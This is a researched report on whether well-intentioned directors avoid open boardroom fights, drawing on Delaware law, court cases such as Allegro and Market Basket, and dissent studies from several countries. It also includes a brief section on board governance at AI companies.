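# How boards of well-intentioned directors behave in high-stakes governance disputes

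## What is assumed about well-intentioned directors?

A board of directors formally controls a corporation and can appoint and remove its chief executive. Companies, hospitals, charities and research laboratories have boards. Directors sometimes disagree about matters the whole organisation depends on, such as who should run it or whether to sell it. Many people expect well-intentioned directors to settle such matters quietly, and they take an open fight over control as a sign that somebody on the board had other motives. Whether they are right is partly a question of fact, and answering it requires understanding what boards are and what directors can do to one another.

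### How a board decides

Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. It acts by majority vote at a meeting, and the usual quorum is a majority of all the directors. On a board of five, three directors can hold a valid meeting and two of them can carry a decision. Directors can also act without meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing. A single objector can therefore force a contested matter to a meeting but can do little to stop it there. The board may also give most of its powers to a committee of selected directors, which allows a majority to deliberate without a colleague it distrusts.

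Boards usually do much less than these powers suggest. Holden Karnofsky, in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, describes a typical nonprofit board as three to ten people, most with jobs elsewhere, who meet every few months and hear updates from the staff. The chief executive leads the decision-making, and most votes are formalities. Board members often know almost nothing about the organisation they have complete power over. Karnofsky drew on his own experience (he sat on five boards when he wrote the essay) and guessed that about half of his observations would apply to companies.

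Such a board's strongest power is removing the chief executive. Directors who give the organisation a few hours a year cannot run it themselves, so they act through the chief executive, who is legally the board's delegate (*Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). If they overrule the chief executive on one decision, the same person still carries it out and reports on the result, whereas a replacement affects every later decision. Stockholders often cannot remove the chief executive themselves. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which stockholders tried to do so by written consent, and the court held that only the board had that power.

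Karnofsky thinks the most important test of a director is whether they will get the chief executive replaced when the mission calls for it, and only then. He quotes a rule of thumb from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman that describes a board's view of its chief executive as a green, yellow or red light. At green, the chief executive decides and the board advises. At red, the board knows it needs a new chief executive. At yellow, the board has doubts. Hoffman warns that inexperienced boards stay at yellow indefinitely, when they should agree on a time limit and on what would end the doubt. On this view, even a friendly, well-run board must be ready to use its power against the chief executive on occasion.

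### Who chooses the directors

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors. Traditionally the candidates with the most votes win, though more companies now require a majority of affirmative votes, according to *Functions And Powers Of Directors*. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director at any time without cause, though they usually need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces this rule through a 2010 judgment. Two factions on a company board must therefore serve together until someone resigns or the stockholders choose between them.

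Nonprofits have no stockholders to elect directors. Some have voting members who do this, but on many boards the directors choose their own successors and only fellow directors can vote a director out. Karnofsky calls this close to zero accountability. A majority can therefore end a dispute by expelling the minority, with no outside electorate to reverse the result.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its stockholders generally elect and remove directors as in an ordinary corporation, but the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires those directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares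 or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no court had ruled directly on the duties of these corporations' directors until July 2026. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for stockholders. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), the judge concluded that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, who have other interests to weigh. The statute contains no formula for weighing them, so two directors can reach opposite conclusions about the same offer and both be doing their job.

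### Good intentions and hard contests

In this report, a well-intentioned director is one who sincerely tries to serve the organisation's purpose and not a private interest. The definition does not require skill or good judgement, so a well-intentioned director may be badly informed or wrong. Nor does it require independence, which means not being an employee and having no material financial tie to management or to the matter being decided. Outsiders can check independence from records, but sincerity is harder to observe. The nearest legal idea is good faith, which means acting with an honest purpose to benefit the corporation and without knowingly neglecting one's duties.

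A hard contest is a dispute in which at least one side uses formal power against the other's will. Removing a director is the clearest example, but excluding one from a decision, issuing shares to dilute someone's votes and filing a lawsuit also count. The Charity Commission's *Conflicts in your charity* (2008), guidance from the regulator for England and Wales, defines a dispute more broadly, as any serious disagreement that could lead to a breakdown in governance if nobody resolves it. Many of these disputes stay soft because the parties argue, delay, concede or accept losing a vote.

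Laster (2013) set out the history of Allegro, a Dallas software company, after a trial in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*. The company's five directors were Eldon Klaassen, its founder and chief executive, two directors from investment funds, and two outsiders. By October 2010 Allegro had repeatedly missed its targets, and the funds' directors were ready to consider a new chief executive. The outsiders thought Klaassen should have more time. One of them, Raymond Hood, urged the others to "find ways to be supportive and make it work", and they agreed. The board then set a more modest budget, and Allegro met its revenue targets for the first three quarters of 2011.

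After that, results collapsed. Klaassen and the funds also disputed the price at which the company would buy back the funds' shares. Over three months in 2012, the other four directors discussed dismissing him without telling him. On November 1, towards the end of a regular meeting, they asked him to leave the room, sent two executives to secure the bank accounts and intellectual property, then called him back and handed him a resolution to dismiss him. All four voted for it and he abstained. They had not warned him because they feared what an angry chief executive might do with access to the company's code, cash and staff. Klaassen still held most of the stockholder votes. He later used them to try to remove two directors, and one of the removals was valid. He also sued to get his job back but lost, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2014, according to Potter Anderson's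 *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp., No. 583, 2013 (Del. Mar. 14, 2014)*.

The tone of a dispute is a poor guide to whether it is soft or hard. The loudest moment at Allegro came in July 2012, when one of the funds' directors slammed down his phone and walked out of a meeting. He came back and the talks went on, so the dispute was still soft. The November meeting was orderly but was a hard contest. Allegro is an imperfect test of good intentions, however, because the funds wanted their money out and Hood admitted that becoming chief executive himself gave him a conflict of interest.

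### Three versions of the assumption

People more often imply than argue that well-intentioned directors avoid hard contests. An article on OpenAI from the business school site INSEAD Knowledge comes close to this claim with the advice that "good board members should not choose sides", but that advice is about how directors should treat quarrelling founders, not how directors actually behave. The assumption also combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

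The frequency version of the assumption is that well-intentioned directors rarely fight openly. *Charity trustee disputes and resilient governance*, by the law firm Birketts, gives this some support. It reports that trustees, a charity's equivalent of directors, generally settle disagreements through respectful debate and a majority decision, but also that disputes that escalate have increased markedly. This is an impression from practice, and even a proper count showing that fights are rare would not explain why. Directors may trust one another, or, as on the boards Karnofsky describes, they may know too little to object to anything. It would be more useful to know how often well-intentioned directors end up in a hard contest once they have discovered that they disagree about something important.

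The diagnostic version is that if a fight breaks out, someone must be acting in bad faith. This does not follow from the frequency version, though it can look like the same claim reversed. In an invented example of 1,000 boards, everybody means well on 950, and 2% of those boards have an open fight, which makes 19 fights. The other 50 each have a director acting in bad faith, and 20% of them fight, which makes 10. Bad faith multiplies the risk tenfold in this example, but about two thirds of the fights take place on boards where everybody means well, so an observer who inferred bad faith from a fight alone would usually be wrong. How far real boards resemble the example depends on how common bad faith is, which is hard to measure.

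Court findings can only partly show whether people on all sides of a dispute were sincere. Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, found that three directors of the grocery chain Market Basket had acted in good faith when they suspended and then dismissed a commercially successful chief executive. This is good evidence that people can start a hard contest honestly, but it does not establish that both sides were honest, because the question at trial was the directors' conduct. Observers of OpenAI did consider that all sides might have been sincere. In *Initial lessons from the OpenAI saga*, the Institute of Directors New Zealand asked whether the directors had all been seeking the company's best interests "but disagreeing on what that means".

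Applied to the design of organisations, the assumption is that an organisation can rely on good people and needs no rules for handling disputes. Founders who believe this will leave gaps in the bylaws, even if nobody states the assumption. Official advice leaves room for such gaps. The Charity Commission's *Disagreements and disputes in charities* treats a disputes clause as something a charity's governing document may contain, and tells trustees without one to do everything they can to reach agreement themselves. The regulator will step in only in exceptional circumstances.

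The design version could be false even if the frequency version were true, because the value of rules for handling a fight depends on how much damage a fight would do as well as how likely one is.

### The reasoning and its weak steps

The argument for the assumption is that directors who share a purpose want the same outcome and, with no private gain at stake, none of them is worse off for giving way. They should therefore be willing to compromise, and so have no reason to use formal power. This argument is sensible and probably describes most board business, but each step still needs evidence when the stakes are high.

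The assumption that directors share a purpose is the least secure. People can agree on a mission statement and still disagree about almost any application of it. Karnofsky's example is a charity whose mission is to help animals everywhere. One director takes this to mean as many animals as possible, which points towards farm animals, while another takes it to mean the kind of help the charity has always given, so they will judge the same chief executive quite differently. Strong commitment may then make the disagreement worse. In the Charity Commission's *Regulator concludes case into Sentebale*, which followed a public falling-out at a children's charity in 2025, the regulator's chief executive said that when things go wrong in charities it is often because passion for the cause "has become a weakness rather than a strength". An earlier head of the regulator also suspected a link between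 trustees' passion and their disputes, according to Charity Times' *Feuding trustees warned ‘not to weaponise’ regulator*. Both gave informed opinions without having measured the effect.

The Sentebale dispute also bears on the design version. It began after the trustees tried a new fundraising strategy in the United States, and it ended with several trustees and both founding patrons resigning. The regulator found no evidence of widespread bullying, or of overreach by the chair or by the Duke of Sussex, one of the patrons. It blamed the weaknesses in the charity's management mainly on unclear roles and policies, which had made the tensions worse. The regulator does not adjudicate internal disputes, so its findings cannot establish that everyone meant well, but they do suggest that missing rules can do harm even when no one acts in bad faith.

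The absence of private gain also matters less than it seems to, because people fight for things other than money. In the Market Basket judgment, Laster repeats an old list of motives that can lead a director away from the corporation's interests, including hatred, envy, revenge, shame and pride. A director with no shares can have all of these. Good motives can also make compromise harder. Someone who wants money can accept part of it, but a director who believes a decision will hurt the people the organisation serves may feel that giving way would betray them.

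Finally, directors who are willing to compromise can do so only when a middle option exists. A budget has a middle figure, but a chief executive either stays or goes, and giving him more time, as Klaassen was given in 2010, only postpones the choice. Even an obvious midpoint does not guarantee a deal. At Allegro, the funds asked $80 million for their shares and Klaassen offered $60 million. An executive told Hood that the company could finance $70 million, but Hood did not pursue it. Those parties had money at stake, so the episode is weak evidence of how disinterested directors would behave.

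### Why AI companies raise the stakes

At an AI company, a few directors may have to decide whether to stop or replace people whom investors and staff support. OpenAI's board did not answer to shareholders when it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Confino (2023) reported that Microsoft could not tell the board what to do, despite backing the company with billions of dollars. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly opposed the decision. Anthropic's founders chose a different structure, a public benefit corporation with a separate trust whose trustees elect some of the directors and pick their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the structure, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose leaves sincere directors at least as much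 room to disagree as the purpose of helping animals everywhere does.

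## How often do directors openly disagree?

Boards meet in private, so disagreement among directors is hard to count. Researchers have used minutes that companies agreed to share, votes that a few countries require companies to publish, and statements by directors who resigned in protest. None of these records directly measures hard contests, in which directors use formal power against someone, because such contests don't always involve recorded dissent and dissent doesn't always lead to one. For example, a director may vote against a proposal and accept losing, and a board may dismiss its chief executive without any independent director dissenting.

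### Minutes from Israeli boardrooms

The most detailed record of ordinary meetings comes from Israel. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines the minutes of eleven companies in which the state held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time, and they asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed.

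The two researchers described their method in a working paper, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2011). The state owned all of nine of the companies and about half of each of the other two. Each company supplied its minutes for one year between 2007 and 2009. Together, the minutes covered 402 board and committee meetings and 2,459 items. Schwartz-Ziv coded every decision by hand, noting whether it followed the chief executive's proposal and whether all the directors voted the same way. Boards went against the proposal outright in 0.9% of cases and followed it only in part in another 1.5%. The vote was not unanimous in 3.3% of cases.

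These rates are low, but each company's board and committees made roughly a hundred decisions in the year, so 2.5% amounts to two or three on which the chief executive's proposal did not pass intact. Boards resisted more often on personnel and benefits (4.5%) than on business matters (1%). Management presented them with only one option 99% of the time.

Directors disagreed much more in discussion than in their votes. Those who had argued against a proposal often voted with the majority without having changed their minds. At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too large. One board insisted on cuts and got them, and its disagreement is counted in the 2.5%. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved it unchanged, so their objection is not counted.

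It is unclear how closely these companies resemble others. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected directors with more money at stake to be more active, but noted that directors of large listed companies, when interviewed, had also described boards as avoiding confrontation. Because the Israeli directors had so little to gain personally, they may be more like the nonprofit directors Karnofsky describes than like those of a typical listed company.

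### Published votes in China and Korea

Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose when an independent director dissents, who it was and why. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case up to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings. Dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings and affected 3.0% of listed companies in an average year. Over the whole period, 5.9% of independent directors dissented at least once. Of the 859 proposals, 597 had a single dissenter.

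Nearly a third of the disputed proposals concerned investments, mergers or restructuring. Another 16% were related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its controlling shareholder or other insiders. Choosing or removing directors and executives accounted for 14%.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain who dissented. Dissenters tended to be younger and better known, and to sit on more boards. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and people who ran other companies were the least likely. Directors who shared a home region, university or former employer with the company's leaders also dissented less. The average dissent rate on these split proposals was 34%, and directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second.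 Chinese rules allow only two terms, so second-term directors don't risk losing reappointment if they dissent.

Dissenters were less likely to keep their seats. About 10.7% left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of their colleagues, and companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters but 55.6% of the others. However, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than colleagues on the same board, a modest gain that went mainly to directors who had been little known before. Dissenters were also less likely to be penalized personally when regulators punished the company.

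Boards passed 92% of the proposals that drew dissent, which is unsurprising when independent directors hold only about a third of the seats. But share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, press coverage jumped, and the securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. Jiang and colleagues therefore regard dissent in China mainly as a way of informing people outside the company. The rule that makes dissent visible could also make it rarer, because a director who expects a no vote to bring in the regulator may have good reason to settle the matter before the vote.

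Korean directors' objections had much more effect. In a preliminary draft, *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards*, Kim and Oh (2017) examined 43,622 proposals at large listed companies between 2001 and 2014. Boards rejected, deferred or modified about 1% of them, or roughly one every four years for the average board, which voted on 23 proposals a year. But when at least one outside director dissented, only 27% of proposals passed unchanged.

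Part of the explanation is probably that independent directors had a slight majority on the average Korean board, so they could win votes. Korean companies also published the votes only later, before the shareholders' meeting, which made dissent less useful as a public statement. Directors may have saved their objections for proposals they expected to defeat, so the 27% does not mean that any lone objector could stop a plan. But it suggests that independent directors can be fairly powerful as a group even when they rarely dissent, and that the Chinese pass rate is a poor guide to boards where they hold most of the seats.

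### Disputes that reach the public

In most countries a company need not disclose how its directors voted, so dissent becomes known when a director chooses to reveal it, the press takes an interest, or a regulator asks. Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016), in *Dissenting Directors*, searched Italian company filings and the financial press from 2003 to early 2016 for independent directors in open conflict with a board decision. They found 37 events at 26 companies, about a tenth of those listed in Italy. That is roughly one event a year for every hundred companies, whereas in China three companies in every hundred reported dissent each year. The gap is weak evidence that Italian directors disagree less often, because Chinese companies had to publish every dissent and Italian ones did not.

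The 37 events involved 26 resignations, 23 votes against and 5 abstentions. Directors who resigned mostly objected to how the company was governed, while those who voted against a proposal most often objected to a related-party transaction. Marchetti and colleagues compared these cases with 73 in which an independent director had left or abstained without stating a disagreement. Minority shareholders, who can elect at least one director under Italian law, had chosen 42.5% of the directors in open conflict but only 5.4% of the others. Whether a director objects in public therefore seems to depend a good deal on who appointed them. Open conflict was also more common where ownership was less concentrated and where different people served as chair and chief executive.

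Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, studied American disputes that had gone further, with at least one director leaving the board. According to Gerdes, in an article of the same name from the University of Alabama, where Agrawal teaches, they started from about 1,100 resignations accompanied by a letter and found 181 that were caused by a dispute. The disputes, which dated from 1995 to 2006, were about strategy, finance, how the board functioned, or managers who put their own interests before the stockholders'. Directors who had joined recently were more likely to be involved, as were entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers.

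Share prices fell significantly on average when news of a dispute came out, and fell further when the departing director was an insider. The companies had been performing poorly, and were more likely to be delisted from their stock exchange in the following year. These findings don't show that the disputes caused all the damage, since directors of a failing company have more to argue about, and a resignation may alert investors to trouble that already exists.

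### How often boards force out a chief executive

Dismissals are a better measure of how often boards use their strongest power. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach list three earlier counts for large listed companies. One, based on the companies' own press releases, put forced departures at 4% of all chief executive departures. The other two, based on newspaper reports, put them at 16% and 17%. Because these are shares of departures, they don't show how likely a board is to dismiss its chief executive in a given year.

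Converting the forced shares into yearly rates requires an assumption about how long chief executives stay. If they stay eight years on average, one company in eight changes its chief executive each year. If 16% of those changes are forced, about 2% of companies force out their chief executive each year, compared with 0.5% if 4% are forced.

Both figures may be too low. Four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year of the minutes. The board had forced at least two of those departures, although they looked voluntary. In one case, a young chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at daily management, and stopped giving the board the operating figures when they got worse. The directors agreed that they needed somebody else, and several of them told him so more than once. He found a well-paid job elsewhere, and the company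 announced that he had accepted a new position and thanked him for his contribution. If half of all departures were forced in this way, the yearly rate on the same eight-year assumption would be about 6%. Four departures are far too few to establish that share, but they show that press reports can miss forced exits.

Whether such an exit counts as a hard contest is also debatable. The chief executive left before the board had to vote. But he presumably left because he knew the board could dismiss him, so its formal power mattered even though the board never used it.

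### What the counts leave out

The largest gap in this evidence is private disagreement. Minutes cover what people say in the meeting, but not what directors say to each other and to the chief executive between meetings. Published votes cover even less, because an objection that leads management to change or withdraw a proposal before the vote leaves no recorded dissent. A count of dissent by independent directors, like the Chinese one, can also miss a hard-fought dispute. When Allegro's board dismissed Eldon Klaassen, he was the only director who did not vote for the dismissal, so such a count would have shown no dissent.

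Public disputes are also not a random sample of all disputes. Until August 2004, an American company had to disclose that a director had resigned over a disagreement only if the director described it in a letter and asked the company to make it public. Since then, the company has had to disclose it if one of its officers knows that the disagreement was the reason. Most of the period that Agrawal and Chen studied falls under the old rule, so their sample leans towards directors who were angry or worried enough to write such a letter. Other directors cite "personal reasons" for leaving, which Marchetti and colleagues consider virtually impossible to check.

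Boardroom disputes are more common than resignations and other public cases suggest, because so many stay private. The public ones are also probably worse than average, because a dispute that directors settle rarely becomes news.

### From a single vote to ten years

Rates per vote or per meeting can also mislead readers about how likely a board is to have a serious clash eventually. The average listed company in China held 7.4 board meetings a year and considered 3.6 proposals at each, according to a survey that Jiang and colleagues cite. That makes about 266 votes in ten years. Suppose that each vote carries a one in a thousand chance of a serious clash. This number is invented, but it is less than half the rate at which Chinese independent directors dissented per proposal. If the votes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one clash in ten years is

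1 − (1 − 0.001)^266 ≈ 0.23

or almost one in four, even though 99.9% of votes pass without trouble.

Votes are not really independent, because disagreement tends to return to the same boards. If 3.0% of Chinese companies had dissent each year and the companies were a fresh draw every time, about 24% would have had some over nine years. In fact the dissent came from only 285 companies, about 11% of the number listed in 2012. (Many of those had been listed for only part of the period, which accounts for some of the difference.)

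If clashes are concentrated in some boards, fewer boards in the example will have one. Suppose a fifth of boards carry all the risk, and each of their votes has a five in a thousand chance of a clash, which leaves the average per vote unchanged. Those boards then have a 74% chance of at least one clash in ten years and the rest have no chance of one, so the figure across all boards falls from 23% to 15%. A founder choosing rules for a new board would want to know which group it will belong to, but can't tell from the average rate.

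### Where the findings conflict

Eirola, Bezemer and Reinhold (2025), in *Boardroom dissent*, reviewed 73 articles published between 1997 and 2023 and found that researchers disagree on what dissent is, who takes part in it, and whether it is something directors do or think. Some articles treat it as a vote, some as a difference of views, and others as behaviour in and around the boardroom. This is probably one reason the results are fragmented.

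Findings on dissenters' careers conflict most sharply. Jiang, Wan and Zhao found that dissenters made a small gain in seats on other boards. But Marchetti and colleagues also summarise two studies that found losses. In a Chinese study by Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna, dissenters often left the market for directorships altogether. In an American study by Cassandra Marshall, directors who resigned in open dissent lost a net 85% of their board seats over five years. The results may differ partly because the studies counted different things. Marshall's directors had resigned, while most of the Chinese dissenters who voted no stayed on the board at least until their term ended. Ma and Khanna used written opinions that independent directors issue jointly, which makes it harder to tell who objected.

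Share prices have not reacted consistently to dissent either. They fell after dissenting votes in China and after disputed departures in the United States. In Italy they fell by 0.7% after votes against a proposal but rose by 2.7% after resignations in protest, although each Italian figure rests on only 19 observations. Younger directors dissented more in China but not in Italy. Xiao, Sun and Weng argue in *The unfriendly board* that dissent may improve a company's performance while also pushing managers towards more deviant strategies. Because both could happen at once, a single average effect would be hard to interpret.

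### What this means for the frequency version

On most boards, well-intentioned directors rarely fight openly in any given year. Formal dissent was uncommon in Israel, China and Korea, although company ownership and disclosure rules differ considerably among them. Dismissals also seem to be uncommon. Open fights are much more likely over a decade, and more likely still on a board with a history of trouble.

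There is less evidence that the directors were well-intentioned, because none of these researchers sorted directors by motive. The subjects of the disputes are at best a hint. Related-party transactions come up often in both China and Italy, and dissenters in those cases may well suspect an insider of self-dealing. Investments and mergers are an even larger category in China, and honest directors can easily disagree about them. But Jiang and colleagues regard them as another area in which insiders may favour themselves, so the topics alone do not show how many disputes had well-meaning people on both sides.

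A unanimous vote can mean that every director likes the proposal or that some have kept their doubts to themselves, and the vote count doesn't show which. The best sign that some directors stay silent comes from China, where first-term directors, who still needed reappointment, objected less than second-term directors voting on the same proposal at the same company. This difference remained after Jiang and colleagues allowed for experience in the industry. However, the comparison covers only proposals that drew at least one objection, and the great majority drew none. To find out how often an important disagreement turns into a hard contest, researchers would also have to count the important disagreements that ended quietly, which are the least likely to leave a record.

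## Why do directors with doubts stay quiet?

Directors who owe their seats or income to the chief executive have an obvious reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The economist Nadya Malenko argues that even completely independent directors who want only what is best for shareholders may be reluctant to disagree with the board's prevailing view. If so, observers can learn little about directors' motives from their silence alone. They also need to know what the directors could find out, what they believed about their colleagues, and what consequences they would have faced for speaking up.

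### Doubts that are hard to confirm

A part-time director's doubt often begins as a suspicion, perhaps after a missed target or an evasive answer. To check it, the director needs information that comes mostly from the chief executive. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) summarises theoretical work on this dependence and cites one test of its effects, which found that when American companies had to add outside directors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, performance fell at the companies that outsiders found hardest to learn about. Management also decides which choices the board sees. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of Israeli boards and found that the boards nearly always received a single option, so a director who disliked it had to come up with an alternative.

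Employees know much more than directors do, but in Karnofsky's experience they find directors mysterious or frightening and tell them little. The chief executive's direct reports often hold back even when a director interviews them for a formal review and promises them anonymity. At a company, poor results or unhappy shareholders may still alert the board. But a nonprofit's chief executive can raise plenty of money while doing a terrible job on the mission, and the directors may have no warning except what employees tell them.

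Waiting for better evidence seems responsible to a well-intentioned director, because challenging a competent chief executive on thin evidence could damage the organisation. But better evidence may never arrive unless somebody asks for it, and asking can look like distrust or meddling. Karnofsky says that when directors ask energetic questions and make demands, it usually feels as if they are causing chaos and wasting everyone's time.

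He suggests that boards appoint one director to talk to employees regularly and in confidence, and that they hold closed sessions without the chief executive or other staff. Whoever runs the meeting should schedule these sessions in advance. If the chair instead asks whether anyone wants one, a director who says yes implies a complaint.

A chief executive can hear very little criticism from a board with many doubts if directors raise them only in closed sessions, without management present. PwC's *Unpacking board culture* describes boards whose directors save their concerns for these sessions and then rely on the lead director, who may or may not pass them on.

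### Power that nobody in particular holds

Well-informed directors may still assume that acting on what they know is somebody else's job. Karnofsky thinks organisations work best when a single person owns each task, with the power to do it, the time to do it well, and the credit or blame for the result. Boards fall far short of this because directors hold their power jointly and it is often unclear what each of them is responsible for. He has seen strong "bystander effects" at crucial moments, with each director waiting for another to act.

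Nonprofit directors who object risk annoying the colleagues who decide whether they keep their seats. The near absence of accountability on these boards doesn't remove that risk, although it does mean that no shareholder or member of the public can punish directors for speaking. It also means that nobody is likely to penalise them for doing nothing.

Karnofsky also blames the way nonprofits choose directors. Many nonprofits look for celebrities, who often have little time for the role and no interest in conflict, or for people who will help raise money. He often sees directors who are not very engaged with the organisation but highly value their friendship with the chief executive and the rest of the board. He would prefer people who care about the mission so much that they are "ready to create conflict over it if needed (and only if needed)". A director whom nobody can imagine causing conflict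 will seem fine more than 90% of the time, he writes, but will fail in the rare cases when the board matters. He is just as wary of people who feel useless when they are *not* causing conflict.

If Karnofsky is right, a director who avoids a hard contest may be failing the mission, even if the motive is kind. His essay rests on experience, not data. He names no organisations, calls the piece quick and informal, and formed more than half of his views while dealing with boards as a funder. People may behave differently in front of a funder, so his account is more useful for explaining how boards go quiet than estimating how many do.

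### Mistaking silence for agreement

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject something but each believes that the others accept it. The Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of PEERS, a small Denver charity that campaigned in the mid-1990s to legalise needle exchanges and so reduce the spread of HIV. After the city council voted against the idea, one outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. Mary Seawell, the vice president, thought this would destroy the charity's credibility. The seven other board members were also uncomfortable, but none of them objected during months of meetings about how to do it.

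Seawell later explained that she had heard nobody object and concluded that she was alone in her doubts. When she spoke, several others quickly agreed with her. The turmoil that followed between them and the outspoken member started PEERS's collapse. The story is one participant's recollection, but everyone in it appears to have wanted only to prevent infections.

A vote count can completely hide this kind of misunderstanding. Suppose five of a board's seven directors doubt a proposal, but each of the five will object only after someone else has. Nobody objects, and the proposal passes 7–0. If one of the five had been willing to object first, the other four would have followed, and a board with the same opinions would have rejected the proposal 5–2.

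To find out whether this happens in companies, researchers need to know what directors think and what they believe their colleagues think. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. They focused mainly on poorly performing companies, where directors had most reason to question the strategy. They predicted that outside directors would underestimate how many colleagues shared their concerns and would therefore say less in meetings, which would make boards less likely to change a failing strategy.

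The survey supported the theory. It also showed that the problem was worse when outside directors differed in gender, education, professional background and industry, and when few of them were friends. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the psychologist Benoît Monin found the friendship result the most thought-provoking, because people usually blame boardroom silence on groups being too close.

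The two views may be compatible because they partly concern different friendships. Westphal and Bednar looked at friendships among outside directors, who can sound each other out before a meeting. Karnofsky's complaint is partly about friendship with the chief executive, which gives a director somebody to protect. In China, Jiang and colleagues found that directors with social ties to a company's leaders dissented less. Social ties can either encourage or suppress doubts, according to both Monin and the survey, and the evidence so far doesn't settle when each happens.

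The survey also has limits. A board may discuss its doubts openly and still keep a struggling strategy because the directors can't think of a better one. And directors of a company in trouble may prefer to say they were privately worried. But these results are the most direct evidence that a board can be quiet while many of its members are unhappy.

### The cost of speaking

Directors who know their colleagues share their doubts may still hesitate to voice them if they expect to be punished for it. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied directors who had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over management. Their colleagues on other boards then shunned them, an informal punishment the researchers call social distancing. They see it as one way the corporate elite resisted pressure from shareholders and others to limit executives' freedom.

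This penalty is unusual because a director who helps restrain the chief executive of one company can lose standing at another where there has been no dispute. Nobody has to threaten the director or say anything, and the director may find it hard to prove that anything has happened.

Social distancing can also silence directors who don't care about being popular. A director has only one vote, so most of what they achieve depends on whether colleagues listen. A director who expects to lose influence by objecting may save it for a more important issue. This is reasonable once, but a director who does it at every meeting may never object to anything.

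Many outside directors are chief executives themselves, which gives them another reason to be gentle. Westphal and Zajac argue in *Defections from the inner circle* that these directors typically support fellow chief executives by resisting tighter board control, as part of a general exchange of favours. They may change sides after their own board tightens its control over them, because they no longer receive the deference they had been returning. Westphal and Zajac tested this argument on about ten years of data from large American companies. A director who becomes more demanding for this reason has not necessarily changed in character.

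The evidence from China suggests that how much dissent harms a director depends on where they look for the next appointment. Jiang and colleagues found a small gain in outside seats among dissenters, which seems to contradict Westphal and Khanna, although a director can win a new seat and still be unwelcome on an old one. The researchers also studied different acts, since the Chinese directors had voted against individual proposals while the Americans had backed lasting limits on executives. A company whose board answers to outside shareholders may value a director with a record of objecting, but a company dominated by its managers probably will not.

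Directors may also misjudge what would happen if they spoke up. Board Agenda's *How silence shapes board decisions* (2025) says boardroom silence is more often due to fear than to apathy, including the fear of being labelled "difficult". It adds that directors tend to overestimate the fallout from speaking up and underestimate how much good it would do. This is a trade magazine's judgement, but it fits the survey evidence on pluralistic ignorance, since a director who wrongly expects to have no allies will also expect more hostility.

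Formal independence removes only some of these pressures. A director with no financial tie to management can still want colleagues' respect. *Too Unsafe to Monitor?* notes that research gives only mixed support to the idea that independent directors monitor executives better, and this desire for respect may be one reason.

### Leaving instead of objecting

A director who has given up on changing a board's mind can leave without explaining why. Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked for such departures among 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010. About 7.5% of directors left in a given year, many because they had reached retirement age. To exclude routine departures, the researchers estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, attendance, other commitments and the company's performance. They called a departure a surprise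 if that chance was above 75%. About 30% of the 7,154 departures were surprises.

Bad news was more common in the following twelve months:

| Event | Average yearly rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings restatement involving irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 percentage points |
| Unusually large monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 percentage points |
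| Any of these, or a poorly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 percentage points |

After adjusting for risk, these companies' shares also returned over 0.3 percentage points a month less than those of companies that had lost no independent director. The researchers found no such pattern after expected departures.

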